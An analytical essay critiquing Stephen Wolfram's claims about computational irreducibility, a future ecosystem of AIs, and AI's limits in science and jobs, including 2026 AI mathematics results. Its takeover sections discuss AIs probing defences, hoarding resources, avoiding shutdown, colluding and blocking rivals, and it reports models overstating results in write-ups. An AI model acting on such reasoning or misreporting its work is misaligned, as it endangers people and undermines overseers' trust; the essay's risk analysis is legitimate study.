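Wolfram also suggests that, apart from accidents from space, nature is in enough of an "equilibrium" that nothing too dramatic will happen. But more than 99 percent of the species that ever lived are extinct, and the worst known mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, most likely began with volcanic eruptions rather than an asteroid. Species can also die out in an ecosystem that has no single winner. The rats, pigs and monkeys that sailors brought to Mauritius competed with one another for food, but the dodo still went extinct.

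Another difference is that a hurricane has no aims. A storm won't search for gaps in a sea wall, but an AI pursuing a goal might search for gaps in the defences against it, so methods that work against nature may fail against AI.

### Why there might be no apex intelligence

Wolfram argues that irreducibility prevents a single "apex intelligence" from dominating everything else, even if AIs improve themselves, because no computational system can be best at everything. Whatever one system achieves, some other system will exceed it. He credits this result to metabiology, a field founded by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who modelled evolution with programs competing to produce the largest number.

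His example concerns Turing machines, which have internal states and a tape on which they write symbols, here only 0 and 1. For any limit on running time, some machine runs longer than that and then halts. This is easy to show, because a machine can count past the limit and stop. The more interesting version restricts the machine's size, meaning its number of states. The busy beaver function, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take from a blank tape before halting, ignoring machines that never halt.

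| States | Longest run that halts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |

An online collaboration proved the value for five states in 2024, and a computer checked the proof. The value for six states is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, meaning 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on.

No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, a program could also solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape by running each n-state machine for BB(n) steps, because a machine that hasn't halted by then never will. Any computable upper bound on BB(n) would also work, so BB(n) must eventually outgrow every computable function.

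This supports Wolfram's claim that the list of champions never ends, but each size of machine has a champion. Of the roughly 17 trillion machines with five states, none that halts runs for longer than 47,176,870 steps. Whole numbers likewise have no maximum, although every finite collection of them has one. The AIs that exist at any time are also a finite collection, so the theorem doesn't settle whether one of them beats all the others.

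The claim that every achievement can be exceeded is also false as stated. A perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some specially constructed problems, any program that solves them can be replaced by one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. This is close to the result Wolfram's claim requires. But Leonid Levin showed in 1973 that when proposed solutions are easy to check, there is a program that is at most a constant factor slower than any other. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and checks what they produce. The constant is so large for programs of any useful length that nobody would build an AI this way, but Levin's result still shows that the absence of a best program isn't a general law of computation.

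An AI wouldn't have to be best at everything to take over. People smell less well than dogs and run more slowly than horses, but they dominate both animals. A lead in a few abilities, such as hacking, persuasion or weapons research, might be enough if the AI gained it early. Wolfram's argument implies that a better program exists mathematically, but an AI that controlled the world's computers could prevent anyone from running it.

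Wolfram concedes that even if an ecosystem is the inevitable final outcome, something else may happen in the shorter term. He writes that the present tendency to centralise AI carries "a certain danger", because a few systems may be less stable than many in equilibrium. He also worries that AIs will inherit a "drive to win" from people, who evolved through a long struggle for life, and he hopes that an AI constitution can break this connection until an equilibrium arrives. These reservations seem more important than the theorem, because people have to survive the short term to benefit from the final outcome.

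In Reason's April 2024 interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he made the more practical argument that once ChatGPT had shown such systems were possible, it became fairly easy for other companies and countries to build their own. He also thinks a society of AIs is "more stable than the one AI that rules them all". The ease of building competing systems is a better reason to expect several AIs than anything about Turing machines, though it depends on followers being able to keep up, which could change.

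### Unpredictable moves and predictable victories

An outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A person playing chess against a strong engine can't foresee its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the engine, yet the person can be almost certain of losing. Wolfram's comparison with nature makes the future with AIs sound open because nobody can work out what they will do, but that doesn't by itself make the outcome unpredictable.

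In Wolfram's terms, the engine's victory is a pocket of reducibility, similar to the large-scale patterns that Israeli and Goldenfeld found in cellular automata. Irreducibility therefore gives no reason to think that people and a much more capable AI would be evenly matched in a conflict.

Computational irreducibility limits what an AI could do, and this is the best part of Wolfram's case. An AI that wanted to take over would have to anticipate how billions of people, other AIs and its own future versions would behave. If much of that behavior is irreducible, the AI can't plan for everything from the start. More computing power would help less than one might expect. For example, running the cellular automaton rule 30 directly for n steps takes roughly n² cell updates, so a million times as much computing allows only about a thousand times as many steps.

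Seeing a thousand times further ahead than an opponent is still an enormous advantage. Conquest also doesn't require perfect foresight, since people have won wars and wiped out species by adjusting as they went along. Irreducibility makes a flawless secret plan less plausible, but it has little bearing on an AI that reacts to surprises faster than we do.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. He debated Wolfram for over four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024. MIRI (2025) reports that he objects to the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

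According to the podcast's own summary, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), the two disagreed about AIs' goals. Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged potential risks but questioned whether AIs would necessarily become goal-directed in the way Yudkowsky fears. According to New Savanna's blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), they did not really engage with each other until the fourth hour. Wolfram also remarked that he had long been used to computers being smarter than him.

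According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's post on the forum LessWrong, Wolfram came to accept that training will probably leave an AI with at least one unintended subgoal, but not that such a goal is usually lethal. His intuition was that the possible goals are something like the possible shapes of mollusc shells, each of which ends up with some role in its environment.

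Yudkowsky's side answers with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This doesn't apply to mollusc shells, which have no goals. One commenter on the post gives the example of an AI with a task that will take decades. A nuclear war might interrupt the task, so the AI has a reason to prevent one, and reliably preventing one would take about as much power as ruling the world.

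The listener, who broadly agrees with Yudkowsky, still couldn't see why almost every goal would make an AI "go hard enough" for this to matter. For example, an AI whose goal is to finish a report by Friday may have no use for the world's uranium. The disagreement seems to depend on this question, and neither irreducibility nor the ruliad resolves it. If anything, irreducibility supports Yudkowsky's argument, because an agent that can't foresee what it will need has more reason to collect money, computers and allies in advance.

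Wolfram also, in effect, brought up rulial space in the debate when he argued that an AI might have a valid conception of physics that is totally alien to ours. The listener replies that we can describe the AI's actions in our own terms and ask whether they kill us. That seems right, because people can die from the actions of a mind whose concepts they don't share.

Another commenter gave a 20 percent chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious frontier AI research within 18 months, and a 6 percent chance that he would become more optimistic. His essay on bigger brains, which came out six months after the debate, doesn't discuss whether such minds would be dangerous. In *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 19 2026 Transcript* (2026), Wolfram describes AI as a tool that works well for people who can break a problem into manageable pieces, and usually badly for those who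 hand over the whole problem.

### Competing AIs as a safeguard

Some researchers want to create an ecosystem of AIs deliberately. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) argue that some misalignment is inevitable, using the arguments from Gödel and Turing discussed earlier. They propose to make use of this misalignment by letting agents with different aims compete, so that no single agent prevails and people can steer the ecosystem in a better direction. They study this with a "change-of-opinion attack", which tests how people and AI agents can shift or neutralise the positions of friendly and unfriendly AIs. They report that human and AI interventions have different effects, and conclude that several strategies may be necessary.

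Undecidability doesn't by itself favour many AIs over one. A group of interacting AIs is also a computational system, and if nobody can guarantee the behaviour of one member, nobody can guarantee the behaviour of the group. The case for competition has to be that some AIs will restrain others.

Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of turning against people, independently of the others. With ten AIs, the chance that all of them do so is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. Ten AIs are therefore much safer than one if the good ones can stop a bad one, but much more dangerous if a single bad one can do irreparable harm, for example by releasing an engineered virus. The AIs might also cooperate at our expense, much as rival companies sometimes fix prices.

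The assumption of independence is doubtful as well. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) recommends diverse groups of AI agents for a different reason, that they may reach better results together, but it also describes how agents can differ. They can vary by chance in their outputs, take on different perspectives that people assign to them, or run on different underlying models. Only using different models makes it likely that a flaw in one will be absent from the others. A thousand agents running on the same model could look like Wolfram's ecosystem and still all fail in the same way. Even separate models may share flaws if their developers trained them on similar data.

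## The claim that AI can never finish science, mathematics or human work

A year after his essay on AI and jobs, Wolfram asked in *Can AI Solve Science?* (March 2024) whether AI could settle every remaining scientific question. His answer was "inevitably and firmly no".

Scientists who know a system's exact rules still have to find out what the rules imply, and Wolfram argues that an AI can't skip irreducible work any more than a person can. It may find pockets of reducibility that people have missed, but some questions will always lie outside them, so discovery never ends.

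Taken literally, this conclusion is true but weak. There is always another sum to do, but people don't usually count that as a limit on calculators. How much AI can do on the questions people care about matters more, and Wolfram ran a series of small experiments to find out.

### What the small networks could learn

The main test used a cellular automaton whose patterns mix simple regions with complicated ones. Wolfram trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. The network received the top half of a pattern and had to continue it. It mostly got the simple patterns right. On complicated ones it was often "vaguely right" but missed the details, and after a small error the rest of the prediction got worse. Wolfram thought more training probably wouldn't help much, though the error had sometimes dropped suddenly during training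 and he couldn't rule out further drops.

Another network, an autoencoder, was trained to compress each picture into two numbers and rebuild it from them. Autoencoders can do this roughly for handwritten digits. After training on 10 million pictures from one cellular automaton, this one produced only very approximate copies, and Wolfram concluded that irreducibility was the reason. But every such picture has a short exact description, however irreducible the rule is, because the rule and the starting row determine every row below it. A starting row of 64 cells would fit into two 32-bit numbers. Rebuilding the picture is harder because it requires running the rule, and a very simple network had little chance of learning to do that.

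Wolfram also gave a network the starting positions and velocities of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, and had it predict their paths. It did decently on simple paths and worse on complicated ones. He counts its failure on the complicated ones as "another piece of evidence" that the three-body problem is irreducible.

A neural network's failure to predict a system is weak evidence that the system is computationally irreducible. Wolfram points out that a success would have shown that a shortcut exists, but a network can fail for many other reasons. The cellular automaton rule 90, for example, has a shortcut, because each cell after 63 steps is the XOR of 64 starting cells. Training improves a network's predictions through small adjustments, but a prediction based on 63 of those 64 cells is no better than a coin toss, so there is almost no gradual improvement to be made. A network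 could easily fail to learn rule 90 from random starting rows, even though rule 90 is reducible.

The most informative experiment was about search. Wolfram took a multiway system in which A can become BBB and BB can become A, and asked for a path from A to BABA. A transformer trained on valid paths did perfectly for a while and then started making mistakes, including moves that the rules forbid. Wolfram then had a network estimate only how far each string was from the destination, while an ordinary program listed the legal moves and took the one with the best estimate. This reached BABA. (Wolfram says that it took slightly more steps than the shortest path, but that can't be right. Counting the letters shows that every path from A to BABA takes nine steps, four that replace A and five that replace BB.)

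Mathematical AIs often divide the work in a similar way. A language model suggests what to try, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) calls this combination neurosymbolic theorem proving.

Wolfram expected little from such methods in research. He reasoned that people choose puzzles and competition problems to be hard but not too hard, while nothing limits the difficulty of open problems. He therefore expected irreducibility to apply fully to open problems, "making it hard for AI to help too much". But he added that better AI might succeed where his experiments had failed, and might change his overall conclusions.

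### The mathematics of 2026

In January 2026, Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics, but that changed within months.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

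On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation method is NP-hard. A fast way to do so would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about prime numbers. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the formal version is 17 million lines of Lean.

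These were among the best-known problems at the frontier, so Wolfram's practical expectation was wrong. He also seems to have been wrong about originality. In 2024 he wrote that a network trained on the existing literature would basically look for "more of the same". The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), writes in *The Mathocalypse* that she found that the proof introduces a completely new code, which she called "alien craziness".

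### A shortcut that few people expected

Another result from October is about shortcuts themselves. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but they still took about 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed number c above zero. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that no method can avoid this exponential growth.

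OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI's proof that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Ignoring smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √(log n). As n grows, the factor multiplying n in this exponent shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm eventually takes less time than 2ᶜⁿ, however small the positive constant c is.

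The multiplier shrinks very slowly, though. With base-2 logarithms and the constant ignored, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.13 when the number of variables has 3,000 digits. Fortnow also notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for other famous problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route.

Two similar beliefs turned out to be false in the same month. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for all three beliefs two years earlier, and published them afterward in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One belief concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The known method took about n² steps, and Anthropic's takes about n^1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, this saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even ignoring constant factors, but it was commonly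 believed that no such saving was possible.

One of Gasarch's reasons was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. The case that rule 30 is irreducible rests mainly on the same kind of evidence, which now looks less reliable. Gasarch had a better reason for believing that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time method, because such a method would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Rule 110 has some support of this type. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that if many processors working at once could predict it very quickly, they could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Nobody has proved anything similar for rule 30. Reducing the work of computing its centre column from n steps to n to the power 0.9992, an improvement as slight as the one for 3SUM, would contradict the answer Wolfram expects to his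 prize question about that computation.

The October results don't contradict the theorems about limits. Some computations still have no large shortcut, and the new algorithm shows only that 3-SAT is easier than people thought. Wolfram can say that an AI found a pocket of reducibility. But he could say this after any success and blame irreducibility after any failure, so his idea is little help in predicting which open problems AI will solve next.

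### Whether the agents skipped the work

The AIs did a great deal of work. If all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a hundred years of work in total. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output, or very roughly ten million words.

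The agents also left far more possibilities untried. If there are ten possible moves at each step, a proof of 100 steps is one of 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, and no computer could try them all. The agents must have been good at guessing which directions were promising, as Wolfram's distance-estimating network was on a tiny scale.

Irreducibility means that certain work can't be skipped, but an AI can still do that work faster than people. Wolfram compares AI with an ideal predictor that jumps straight to the answer. For a mathematician wondering whether to start on a problem, the relevant comparison is between AI and other mathematicians. Even 10,000 agents can't speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before, but they can divide up a search for a proof fairly well. Wolfram recommended combining AI with formal computation, and systems that use proof checkers are closer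 to that than to the networks he tested.

### Choosing the questions

Wolfram responded to the headlines on 28 September 2026, after the Navier–Stokes result but before the others. He says AI is useful to him mainly for mining the mathematical literature. A person has typically read hundreds of papers, while an AI has in effect read millions and can easily try out many combinations of their results. But he argues that great mathematics is defined above all by its questions, and that human imagination guides the choice of those questions. In his view, symbolic integration, which Mathematica largely took over, was never the core of pure mathematics.

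Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who respond to each new AI success by saying that nobody ever doubted it, and then name something else AI hasn't done. He isn't writing about Wolfram, and his complaint would be only partly fair to him. Wolfram had already argued in 2024 that people decide what is interesting, so he didn't invent this point to explain away the new results. But he had also expected AI to struggle with proofs at the frontier, and that part of his argument no longer holds.

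Earlier in September, 25 Fields Medal winners had also argued that the real goal of mathematics is understanding, and that solving problems is a proxy for it. Their declaration, which Tao published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepts that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but warns that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

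Understanding has lagged behind the results. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes result, Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One...* that mathematicians were still working through the proof. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

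But the lag can be short. Two researchers posted simpler disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis within days, and a month later Cook reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), that mathematicians already accept some proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

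For now, people choose most of the questions. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that people gave the AIs the problems and the history of work on them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. However, Anthropic's account of its 3-SAT algorithm suggests the strategies don't always have to come from people.

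Wolfram thinks people will go on choosing questions because no abstract standard of interest exists for an AI to discover. In his view, things become interesting because a civilisation decides to care about them. One of his own examples counts against this. He listed the theorems of basic logic in order, starting with the simplest, and picked out those that don't follow from earlier ones. They were almost exactly the theorems that textbooks name. In this small area, a mechanical rule that uses no information about people closely matched their judgement of what was interesting. Research mathematics is much messier, but the example makes it hard to say that only people can choose questions.

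### Jobs on an endless frontier

In the 2023 essay Wolfram applies similar reasoning to all human work. He argues that irreducibility means there will always be more to do, so automating one activity opens up others. A machine can pursue a goal, but the goal has to come from outside it, so people still decide what to do. Wolfram supports this with data on American occupations since 1850. Farming employed about half of all workers then and employs fewer than 2 percent now, and people moved into a growing variety of other occupations.

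These workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't yet do, so the data can't show what happens if machines can do the new jobs too. Horses are a less comforting example. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, even though Americans were moving more people and goods than ever.

For people to keep working, there must be something they do better or more cheaply than AIs, or that others specifically want a person to do. Deciding what research to do is an obvious candidate. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this ability in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended tasks in AI research. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first. A fixed AI coding agent ran the experiments,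 so the test measured how well a person or model chose experiments and drew conclusions from them. The experts had to do both without AI. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The research group Epoch AI got a very different result when it tested invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their scores are poor evidence about invention.

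In October 2026, people were still better than AI at inventing methods, but the best model was already better than experts at choosing experiments. Computational irreducibility limits people as much as machines, so it doesn't explain this difference. It also gives no reason to expect people to stay ahead at inventing methods.

People set the overall goal in both studies, so neither tests Wolfram's claim that goals must come from outside. But even if he is right, very few people may be needed to supply them. The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents all worked on one problem, which the Clay Institute had put on its list in 2000. Someone could also give an AI a goal as broad as "find important new mathematics" and leave nearly all the choices to it. Wolfram is more convincing when he says that science matters to us through our own experience, which we have to form for ourselves. An AI can't do that for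 us, but we may not be paid for it.
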